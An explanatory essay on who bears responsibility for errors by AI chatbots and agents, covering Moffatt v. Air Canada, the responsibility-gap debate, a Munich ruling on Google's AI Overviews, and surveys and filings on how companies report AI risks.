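Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". News reports often attribute the separate-entity claim to the airline, but it is Rivers's reading of the airline's argument. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

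The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms also failed, because it never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

Rivers awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted tickets would have cost with taxes and fees. He calculated this as C$650.88 and added C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02. The damages should have been C$20 higher because Rivers made two C$10 errors. He used C$1,630.36 as the total price of the two tickets, which cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, instead of C$1,640.36, and he overstated the discounted price of the outbound flight.

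Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care and ordered it to pay, but he did not identify anyone who had been careless, so the decision reveals little about who deserved blame. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have been a generative AI assistant. Rivers's reasoning would apply equally to a generative assistant, because he treated the chatbot like any other page of the site.

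Lawyers have been cautious about *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In a message to a mailing list for legal academics, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases. A commentary titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as a small step from earlier law, which already made companies liable for their pre-programmed tools. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* says the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't come from a small claims court.

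### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think a machine can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. The standard argument comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which long predates generative AI assistants and concerns machines that learn.

Matthias starts with candles. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down the house, that person is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine's operating manual divides responsibility in the same way, by telling the operator what to expect. Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement:

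1. It is just to hold people responsible for a machine's action only if they had enough control over it. That means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so its manufacturer cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. The operator cannot do so either, since no manual can describe the behaviour in advance.
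4. Often nobody can supervise the machine as it works, because it is too fast, has information that the supervisor lacks, or would cost too much to watch.
5. For some of the machine's mistakes, it is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible.
6. Society will not give up such machines, so it has to deal with this gap.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's waiting times will eventually reach an optimum, but could not have predicted that particular wait.

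This argument applies only partly to office assistants. Most assistants do not rewrite their own rules during use, because the developer fixes the model's internal numbers before releasing it. They are still unpredictable, because nobody can foresee everything that staff will type or which replies will be false.

The developer and the employer can, however, estimate how often the assistant will be wrong. Matthias dismisses such statistics as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", since a good average doesn't guarantee that the next result will be right. His dismissal seems hasty. A brewery that knows one bottle in 10,000 will burst cannot predict which customer will be hurt, but few people would excuse it for selling the bottles without a warning.

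The claim about supervision is also weaker in an office. Matthias discusses software that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He says that experts can't check each diagnosis there, and that nobody would need the software if experts were available. But an employee can read a draft email in less time than it would take to write one. The claim holds better for a public chatbot that answers thousands of customers with nobody reading the replies.

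Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look larger than it is. In another of his examples, a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, but somebody still bears the cost. He notes that societies spread such costs through taxes and insurance, so victims can be compensated even when no one is to blame.

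### The reply that whoever deploys the tool is responsible

In a footnote, Matthias mentions the main reply to his argument, conceding that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* that type of lift if it did not properly warn buyers of the dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but it is probably the most important one for an office assistant, because someone decided to use the tool even though nobody controls each sentence it produces.

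The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make a legal version of this argument. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports their view that an AI agent is an agent of the person or organisation that deploys it. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their inaccuracies, and Schneier and Sanders see no reason to treat it more leniently because it used software.

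Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 200,000 questions a year, and tests find a costly error in 0.5% of its answers. The airline cannot predict which customers will be misled, but it can expect about 1,000 a year. At C$650 each, their claims would total C$650,000. The airline could fix the chatbot, restrict it to giving links, or accept the errors and set money aside for claims. If it keeps the chatbot running unchanged, it knows the relevant facts and has several alternatives, so it meets Matthias's own condition for control.

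This reply is less convincing when nobody at the firm chose the tool. If a software update adds an assistant to an employer's email program overnight, an employee may use it the next morning to answer a customer. The vendor decided to switch the assistant on, so the vendor is the better candidate for blame at first. The employer becomes more blameworthy once it knows about the assistant and leaves it on without any rules. A ten-person firm with no IT staff may never make a real decision about it. The customer can still bring a claim against the firm, since the email came from there.

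The reply also barely addresses the case of a careful deployer. Suppose the airline had tested its chatbot thoroughly, found almost no errors and corrected each one within a day. Deploying it would have been reasonable, and nobody would deserve much blame if it occasionally misled a customer. That customer might lose in court, because negligent misrepresentation requires a lack of reasonable care. Better testing could therefore leave a few victims without compensation, unless the law made deployers pay regardless of fault.

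### One false sentence and many hands

Office assistants also raise the opposite difficulty, in which several people each had some control. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*, after Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it.

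Thompson rejects two common ways of assigning responsibility, arguing that both distort the idea. *Hierarchical responsibility* blames the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision. *Collective responsibility* blames the whole group, which can leave no individual answerable. He prefers to judge each person by whether they helped cause the result and whether they acted willingly. The excuse "it would have happened without me" responds to the first test, while "I did not know" and "I had no choice" respond to the second.

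A hypothetical shop sells washing machines. A customer emails to ask how long the guarantee covers the motor. The assistant in the shop's email program searches the shop's files, finds an old policy and drafts the reply "Your guarantee covers the motor for ten years." The current guarantee lasts five. An employee sends the draft, the customer buys a machine because of the reply, and the motor fails in the seventh year. The repair costs £250.

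| Party | What it could know | What it could change | What it could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model makes errors on tests | Training, including how readily the model says it is unsure | Test results, but probably not this email |
| Software vendor | How often the search finds the wrong document | The search, the default settings and whether drafts show their sources | Performance on sample files |
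| Employer | Which policy is current and who uses the assistant | The files, the rules for staff and the time allowed per email | A sample of sent emails |
| Employee | That assistants make mistakes, and perhaps the real guarantee | The sentence | The current policy, before sending |
| Customer | Only what the email says | Nothing in the email | The written guarantee, but with little reason to doubt the shop |

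The developer, the vendor, the employer and the employee all contributed to the false sentence. The sentence alone is not enough to decide how much blame each deserves. If the shop left both policies in the same folder without dates, the employer is mostly to blame. If the old policy was clearly marked as expired and the search software retrieved it anyway, the vendor deserves more of the blame. The employee has a good excuse if the shop allowed one minute per email, but a poor one if the draft linked to a policy dated 2019 and the employee had plenty of time to open it.

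Even though the developer knew nothing about washing machines, it contributed to this error and many others like it if it trained the model to sound equally confident whether or not the documents agreed.

Working out who is responsible requires a record of what the assistant retrieved, what it drafted and what the employee changed. Without that record, the shop cannot explain the error, even if it is willing to cover the cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the broader point that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to ascribe responsibility after something goes wrong.

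### The moral crumple zone

When several parties are involved, blame tends to fall on whoever handled the output last. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system, despite having had only limited control over it.

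Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. A relief valve then opened as designed but jammed open, and water drained out. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

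Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But managers had known about the blocked pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had built a control room that misled its users. Early news coverage focused on the operators because their mistakes were the most visible.

An office creates a similar arrangement when it gives staff an assistant and requires them to check everything it writes. Suppose an employee handles 150 drafts a day and needs four minutes to check each one against the files. Checking them all would take ten hours. The rule makes employees formally responsible for errors they don't have time to catch in a normal working day, and the employer can cite it afterwards.

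Blaming the last person to handle a draft is sometimes fair. The junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons had a warning from the assistant and could have looked up the rule. Courts that sanction lawyers for citing invented cases are punishing people who have the training and the duty to check. A reasonable test is whether the person had enough time, access to the source, and the authority to reject the draft. If any of these was missing, much of the blame belongs to whoever arranged the work.

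### What contracts shift

Contracts can move the cost of an error from one company to another, regardless of who is at fault. Terms for AI software typically state that output may be inaccurate and that the customer must check it before relying on it. This *disclaimer* makes it harder for the customer to recover its losses from the vendor. Many contracts also cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees paid over the previous year. A customer that pays £20 a month for each of 50 users pays £12,000 a year. If the vendor were liable for an error that cost the customer £100,000, the customer would still bear £88,000 under such a cap.

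An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses from a particular kind of claim. The indemnities that large AI companies advertise mainly cover copyright claims over the output, so a firm that relies on one may have no protection if its assistant gives a customer a false guarantee.

These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. The washing-machine customer has no contract with the software vendor, and the vendor's disclaimer does not reduce what the shop owes. The shop could put a disclaimer in its own terms, but consumer law may limit its effect. Kelvin Low, writing on the same mailing list as Hedley, wondered what Air Canada's missing terms contained and whether they would have been enforceable against a consumer. The airline never produced them, so the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not decide these questions.

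### Insurers' exclusions

Businesses usually insure against customer claims, but some insurers are excluding AI errors. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as making businesses pay for their chatbots' invented answers.

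The effect of an AI exclusion depends on the type of policy. General liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage, and claims such as defamation. It would not normally have covered Moffatt's loss, which was purely financial. An exclusion would matter more if a chatbot gave dangerous instructions for a gas heater or falsely accused a competitor of fraud. Professional liability policies cover bad advice, so a consultancy or an accounting firm should look for AI exclusions there.

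Insurers have some reason to be cautious about covering AI errors. Thousands of firms may use the same model and suffer from the same fault in the same week, whereas a human adviser who misunderstands a rule misleads one client at a time. Claims that arrive together are harder to insure than independent ones. But excluding these errors from cover can leave the victim uncompensated, because a small uninsured firm may be unable to pay what a court awards.

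### Google's AI Overviews in court

Courts have issued relatively few rulings on generative AI (Techdirt, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026). One of the most important came from a regional court in Munich on 28 May 2026. It concerned Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. They had made false claims about two German publishers, including that they were involved in subscription scams and operated under shifting names (Vetrugno, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, 2026).

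Search engines in Germany have some legal protection for results that merely point to other people's pages. In LG München I (2026), a Munich court refused to extend that protection to Google's AI Overviews. According to the editors' headnotes published with the judgment, these summaries are Google's own content, and Google is directly liable for false statements of fact in them that harm a company's reputation.

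PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the court's three reasons. First, AI Overviews are worded independently of the pages they draw on. Second, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. Third, if the law treated them as search results, victims of a machine-generated falsehood would have no remedy, because there is no other author to sue.

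Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this, much as Rivers had rejected Air Canada's argument about the linked page. Google later told The Decoder that it designs the summaries to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That describes an intention but does not address the finding that none of the cited pages contained these claims.

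The ruling is an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. It did not award damages. Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). The case was simpler than the washing-machine example because Google built the model, ran the search and published the result, so the court did not have to divide responsibility among several companies.

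An American court had reached a different result a year earlier in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and soon established that the claim was false, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered a loss.

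Warnings therefore helped OpenAI in Georgia, while an appeal to users' caution failed in Munich. Besides the judges' attitudes, the claims and the harm also differed. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault to get them, whereas the German publishers wanted the false statements to stop, which German law allows without proof of fault. One false answer to a sceptical journalist is also less harmful than a summary that Google shows to anyone searching for a company. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues that US courts should hold the companies responsible.

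### When assistants act

An assistant that only writes text can do little harm until someone believes or forwards it, but an agent can send an email, place an order or delete a file itself, so a mistake may take effect before anyone has noticed it.

Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance on a false statement. If an AI agent had mistakenly cancelled Moffatt's ticket, there would have been no statement to rely on, and the natural claim would have been for breach of contract. That claim might be easier to win, because a customer who has paid for a flight does not usually have to prove that the airline was careless in failing to provide it.

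Agents can also bind their deployers to contracts with other people. Suppose that a firm's AI agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50, at £80 each. The supplier sees an ordinary order from a regular customer and ships the chairs. The firm will probably have to pay the £40,000, or negotiate a return, because the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake. The firm's position would be better if the supplier knew that the firm had only 40 employees.

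Matthias noted that software agents act out of their creator's sight, so the creator may learn of a fault much later. But an employer often has more control over an agent's actions than over an assistant's wording. The employer cannot list in advance every false sentence an assistant might write, but it can decide which accounts an agent may open and how much the agent may spend. A £5,000 limit on each order would have allowed the correct £4,000 purchase and blocked the £40,000 one. An employer that set no limit would struggle to claim that it lacked control.

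Schneier and Sanders's principle is therefore at least as persuasive for agents as for chatbots, but it leaves some cases open. If an employee connects a personal agent to a work account without permission, it is unclear whether the employee or the employer deployed it. And if a customer's shopping agent and a retailer's sales agent agree on an absurd price, each side is responsible for its own agent, but that does not settle who bears the loss.

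### Whom the public expects to act

In their survey of 960 people in the United States, Li and colleagues also asked who should address the potential harms of generative AI. Participants answered in their own words and could name more than one group.

| Who should address the harms | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Regulators and government bodies | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| Users | 11.6% |
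| The general public | 7.1% |

About three in ten (29.5%) said that the work should be shared. Participants tended to look to governments and AI companies to deal with how developers collect data, how much energy and water the systems use, and whether the tools have proper safeguards. One participant named the AI companies because "They built it". Participants tended to expect users to verify what an assistant writes and to avoid depending on it too much.

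The question was about who should *address* harms, not who deserves blame or should pay. Someone could blame a careless lawyer for a fake citation and still want the government to prevent the next one. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on blame, in which people overwhelmingly held an algorithm's developers or users responsible for the harm it caused.

The sample was also unusual in that 93% of participants had used a generative AI tool and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey the paper cites. Regular users may be more forgiving of the companies, or more aware of what a user can reasonably check.

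Li and colleagues do not include businesses that deploy assistants among the groups they discuss, although such a business had to pay in *Moffatt*. This may be because, in most of the survey's scenarios, participants imagined using a chatbot themselves, with no employer or shop between them and the AI company.

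## What companies report and disclose about their response

Businesses describe their response to AI risks mainly in surveys that their managers fill in and in public documents such as annual reports. The two give very different impressions. In the best-known survey, only 11% of firms had no responsible-AI policy at the end of 2025. Yet an estimated 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies had not publicly acknowledged any AI risk by early 2026.

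### The AI Index and McKinsey survey

Stanford HAI, which publishes the AI Index, runs the survey with McKinsey. The first wave, in 2024, had 759 respondents, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes them as leaders in fields including law, engineering, risk and finance. The second wave ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and had about 500 respondents. All of them were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Stanford HAI labels this wave 2025 and notes that it includes no responses from China.

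| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No responsible-AI policy | 24% | 11% |
| Consider inaccuracy a relevant risk | 60% | 74% |
| Actively mitigate inaccuracy | 55% | 71% |
| Average maturity, out of 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Cite lack of knowledge and training as an obstacle | 51% | 59% |
| Had an AI incident | 8% | 8% |

The drop in the share of firms without a policy is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about four points. Some of the drop may come from a change in who answered the survey. Firms that employ someone to govern AI probably have a policy, so a survey of those employees will include few firms without one.

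The share of all respondents who said their policy had improved business operations rose from 32% to 36% because more firms had policies. Among firms that had one, the share fell from 42% to about 40%.

Nearly every firm that worries about inaccuracy says it is mitigating the risk, but the gap between concern and mitigation is wider for other risks. In 2025, 54% of respondents considered personal privacy a relevant risk and 44% were mitigating it. For unintended actions by AI systems, the figures were 44% and 29%. "Actively mitigating" could range from running regular accuracy tests to telling staff in a handbook to check the output.

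The maturity score measures how far a firm has developed its responsible-AI practices. A firm at level 1 has developed basic practices, and one at level 2 is integrating them into its work. At level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 it runs a comprehensive programme. An average of 2.3 means most firms were still integrating their practices. McKinsey calculated the first average from four areas and then added a fifth, the control of AI agents, in which only about 30% of firms reached level 3. The addition probably lowered the second average and made the improvement look smaller than it was.

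Regional scores deserve less weight. For the first wave, McKinsey reported a score of 2.4 for the United States, while Stanford HAI reported 2.1 for North America. These scores are hard to reconcile unless many respondents came from Canada or Mexico and scored low.

After lack of knowledge, the most common obstacles were budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). Only 14% of respondents cited a lack of executive support, but many respondents were probably executives themselves.

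### Owners, budgets and frameworks

Companies differ in which department runs AI governance. Information security had the main responsibility at 21% of firms in 2025, followed by risk and compliance (19%), dedicated AI governance roles (17%), and data and analytics (13%). Nobody was in charge at 5% of firms, down from 9%. The share of firms that put a dedicated governance role in charge rose from 14% to 17%, but Stanford HAI's summary mistakenly says that these roles "grew 17%".

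McKinsey reports that firms with a governance role or an audit and ethics team in charge of responsible AI had an average maturity of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for firms with nobody in charge. The 1.8 average is based on only about 25 firms. Appointing someone may help, but firms that already take responsible AI seriously are also more likely to appoint someone.

Large firms budget far more for responsible AI than small ones. Among firms with revenue of at least $30 billion, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more and 22% at least $50 million. Most firms with revenue under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. The large budgets are still modest relative to revenue. $50 million is less than 0.2% of $30 billion in revenue, the same proportion as $1 million for a company with revenue of $600 million.

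The survey also asked which rules and standards influenced firms' decisions about responsible AI. Firms most often cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law (60%), followed by the EU AI Act (43%), ISO/IEC 42001 (36%) and NIST's framework (33%). These are shares of firms that felt some influence, so the 36% is weak evidence of how many hold an ISO certificate.

The share of firms that reported no regulatory influence fell from 17% to 12%, but some of the fall may come from the ISO and NIST options added in the second wave. A firm that followed only NIST could not have picked it in 2024.

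### Did incident response get worse?

The survey's most repeated finding is that the share of organisations rating their response to AI incidents as "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. According to McKinsey, these ratings came only from the 8% of respondents in each sample who had experienced incidents, although Stanford HAI's wording suggests that every organisation answered.

Eight per cent of 759 is about 61 firms in the first wave, and 8% of 500 is about 40 in the second. The exact counts appear to be 64 and 38, the only numbers near 8% of each sample that fit all the published percentages, including those for the number of incidents per firm. If so, 18 of 64 firms chose "excellent" in the first wave and 7 of 38 in the second, and there would have been no fall if four more firms in the second wave had chosen it.

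If these firms were a random sample, the margin of error on the difference would be:

**1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 64 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 38) ≈ 16 percentage points**

The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 26-point fall to a 6-point rise. The drop in "excellent" ratings alone is not good evidence that incident response got worse.

The other ratings give a stronger reason for concern. The share of affected firms that called their response "good" or "excellent" fell from 67% to 42%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this 25-point fall, since the margin of error is about 20 points. But the second wave surveyed different firms, and people who specialise in AI governance may judge an incident response more harshly than other managers.

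Among affected firms, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, but by the same reconstruction, the number of such firms was 19 in both waves. The share rose mainly because the number of firms with only one or two incidents fell from 27 to 11.

### Why the share of firms with incidents ranges from 8% to 95%

A survey by Infosys, an IT services company, found far more incidents. Of the 1,500 senior executives surveyed, 95% said they had experienced at least one "problematic incident" with AI at work, CIO Dive reports.

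| Survey | What counted | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index and McKinsey | An event that led to harm, such as injury, a breach of legal rights or damage to property | 8% |
| Accenture and Stanford | Five types of incident over two years, such as privacy violations and model bias | 46% to 56% for each type |
| Infosys | At least one "problematic incident" | 95% |

The definitions probably explain most of this range. The AI Index survey used the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm of a listed kind. If an AI assistant invents a figure and a colleague corrects it before the report goes out, that is not an incident under this definition, but an executive could fairly call it problematic. Attacks on AI systems were the most common type in the Accenture survey, at 56%, and an attack can fail without harming anyone. Large companies also have more AI systems that can go wrong.

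The 8% figure is probably too low even by its own definition, because a firm can report only the harms it knows about. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a guarantee, for example, may never complain.

### What the largest companies disclose

The disclosure study by Saeri and colleagues, published in October 2026 by the research group MIT FutureTech, relied on what companies had published. It covered the world's 100 largest companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The researchers searched company websites in January and February 2026 and added each company's latest annual report, along with documents that AI agents found elsewhere. In June they emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied. The final collection had 539 documents.

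A keyword search with 165 terms found 7,085 passages about AI. A language model then checked whether each passage acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and a person reviewed the evidence and decided whether the company had acknowledged each risk. Product descriptions that mentioned no risk did not count, and general remarks about privacy counted only if the company linked them to AI.

These judgements can be difficult. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, pairs of human coders scored between 0.43 and 0.72 on whether a passage acknowledged any risk. The model agreed with human coders somewhat better, at 0.64 to 0.88. An Intel document warned that people can manipulate language models into spreading "misinformation, phishing emails, or social engineering attacks". The researchers classified this warning as fraud because their false-information category covers only unintentional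 errors.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. To estimate the figure for the largest 1,000, the researchers counted each randomly chosen company nine times, since those 100 stood for 900. The published result implies that about 65 of them were silent:

**(32 + 9 × 65) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 62%**

The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 70%.

Companies in some industries were much less likely to disclose risks than companies in others. Among the 100 largest companies, those in software, media and telecommunications acknowledged an average of 7.1 risks, while financial companies averaged 2.9. A group made up mostly of mining, oil and manufacturing companies averaged 0.6. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a mining company that uses AI to draft emails has less to disclose than Google.

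Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity, including disruption to creative industries. Before generative AI, most large companies already had lawyers and security teams working on discrimination, fraud, privacy and cyberattacks, which may be why these risks appear so often.

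### False information and overreliance

Companies mentioned the risks closest to everyday office errors less often. Only 16 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that AI can unintentionally produce false information, and the estimate for the largest 1,000 is 8.8%. For overreliance and unsafe use, which includes trusting an AI system too much, the corresponding figures were 6% and 1.5%.

Half of the 16 companies that acknowledged false information were in the software, media and telecommunications group. Four of the 21 financial companies acknowledged it, and none of the 21 acknowledged overreliance, although finance workers are among the heaviest users of generative AI.

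The 16% is not directly comparable with the 71% of survey respondents who said they were mitigating inaccuracy, because Saeri and colleagues put unreliable performance in a separate category, which 18% of the largest companies acknowledged. Even if no company appeared in both groups, the total would be 34%, less than half of the survey figure.

Some of the acknowledgements are also close to boilerplate. Fortinet, a cybersecurity company, warned in its 2024 annual report that AI may create "content that appears correct but is factually inaccurate". Hilton, a hotel group, used the same eight words in its report for that year. The warning applies to both companies, but it gives no detail about where either one uses AI or who checks the results.

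### How disclosure compares with expert opinion

The researchers compared the acknowledgements with ratings from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of 272 AI experts in late 2025. The study ran three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause different levels of harm by 2030 if nobody took new measures against it.

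| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest companies | Experts' estimated chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 44% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 37% |
| False information | 16% | 52% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 35% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 54% |
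| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 53% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 50% |

(*Dangerous capabilities* are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm. *Competitive dynamics* means an unsafe race to release AI. *Power centralisation* means that those who control AI gain too much power.)

Across all the rated risks, companies were no more likely to acknowledge the ones that experts considered more severe. The correlation was −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero.

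This does not show that companies misjudge their own risks, because the experts were asked about harm to the whole world, while annual reports mainly cover risks to the company and its investors. For the experts, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Power centralisation may harm society while benefiting the company that gains the power, so its absence from annual reports is unsurprising. Saeri and colleagues similarly say that companies tend to neglect risks when the harm falls on other people.

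The expert ratings are uncertain. They average personal beliefs about events that mostly have not happened, and the experts rated severity only for risks in their own field. Overreliance ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may miss something the experts care about. Overreliance may also matter mostly because it makes other harms worse, since a false statement does more damage when nobody checks it.

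Experts also rated how responsible each group should be for addressing each risk, and gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose models and to governments and regulators. They rated deployers' responsibility at a mean of 4.0 out of 5 for false information and 4.1 for overreliance. Of the deployers among the 100 largest companies, 17% acknowledged the risk of false information and 6% acknowledged overreliance. For every role in the study, there was no apparent link between how responsible experts considered a company for a risk and whether the company acknowledged it.

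Companies were somewhat more likely to acknowledge a risk when their sector was more vulnerable to it. Each extra point on a five-point vulnerability scale raised the chance by 7.4 percentage points. But companies in sectors that experts rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk still did not acknowledge it 77% of the time.

The sample omits OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was a listed company when the researchers selected it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for both studies and reviewed their design. Some companies in the disclosure sample also fund MIT FutureTech. The researchers state that no funder influenced the results, which are unflattering to large companies.

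### AI risks in US annual filings

Companies on US stock exchanges must describe their most significant risks in a yearly filing called a 10-K, and a false or incomplete filing can lead to lawsuits or criminal charges. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these filings for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in the section on risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In a check of 385 keyword matches, only two had nothing to do with AI.

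The researchers also read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies' filings. Legal and competitive risks were the most common, and many statements were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing. Companies that mentioned AI risks in 2024 averaged only a few sentences about them.

About 26% of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but did not mention it in the description of their business. Some of them may face a real threat from competitors' AI or from criminals who use it. Others may have added a warning on their lawyers' advice, because a company that has warned investors is in a better position if AI later causes a loss.

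The 43% is not directly comparable with MIT FutureTech's estimate that 38% of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledge a risk. It is slightly higher even though the filings include thousands of smaller firms, but the filings study applied a looser test. "Our competitors may adopt AI faster than we do" counts as a mention of AI in the risk section, but it does not clearly fit any of the 24 risks in the MIT FutureTech study. The samples also differ, because MIT FutureTech looked at companies worldwide, fewer than half of which had headquarters in the United States.

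### Why surveys and public documents disagree

Surveys and documents cover different firms, and firms that have done something about AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 firms have an AI policy, and 10% of those firms answer the survey but only 2% of the others do. The survey would receive 40 replies from firms with a policy and 12 from firms without one, so about 77% of respondents would have a policy, compared with 40% of all firms.

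Respondents also have reasons to give flattering answers. Someone in charge of AI governance who rates how well the firm does it is partly rating their own work. Results from the AI Index survey suggest that some answers were generous. In the second wave, 25% of respondents said that their policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, but only 8% reported having had any. It seems more likely that many respondents were relying on an impression rather than a count than that policies had eliminated incidents at the other firms, because the share reporting incidents was also 8% in the first wave.

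Public documents probably err in the other direction, because anything a company publishes can be used against it. Investors may sue a company that hid a risk, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has fined companies for exaggerating what they do with AI. A broad warning with few promises is therefore the safest text for a lawyer to approve, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found something close to that.

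A company may act on AI risks without disclosing it. A bank, for example, might test its assistant every month but publish nothing, either to avoid helping competitors or because nobody asked. A company can also copy a warning into its annual report without changing how anyone works. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some measure against AI risks, while 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a measure without acknowledging a risk. Companies that did both rarely explained which measure addressed which risk.

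The true figure for policies probably lies between the survey figure and the disclosure figure, but neither source measures whether the policies work. The survey by Accenture and Stanford researchers came somewhat closer by scoring two kinds of maturity. *Organisational* maturity includes support from the chief executive and processes for identifying risks. *Operational* maturity covers safeguards in the systems themselves, such as testing against attacks. According to Stanford HAI, organisational maturity advanced notably between 2024 and 2025, while operational maturity lagged. In the same survey, 64% of organisations leaned towards putting safety before innovation, but 58% were exploring AI agents with minimal supervision.

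### Surveys paid for by sellers

Many surveys on responsible AI come from companies that sell help with it. Their estimates of how many firms do it well vary enormously:

- Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* reports that 2% of companies meet its standards.
- McKinsey found that about 30% reach level 3 or higher in strategy, governance or the control of AI agents.
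- PwC (2025) found that 61% of 310 US business leaders placed their organisation in one of its top two stages.

The firms surveyed cannot differ as much as these results do. Infosys applied its own demanding standard, while PwC let leaders choose the stage that described their firms. Either result can help sell consulting, since a low score suggests that a client needs help and a high one suggests that its competitors are ahead.

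In a survey for a 2025 report by the research firm IDC, 78% of organisations claimed to trust AI fully, but only 40% had invested in making their systems trustworthy through measures such as governance and explainability. SAS, which commissioned the report, sells analytics and AI governance software. It therefore has a commercial interest in the finding, though this doesn't make it false.

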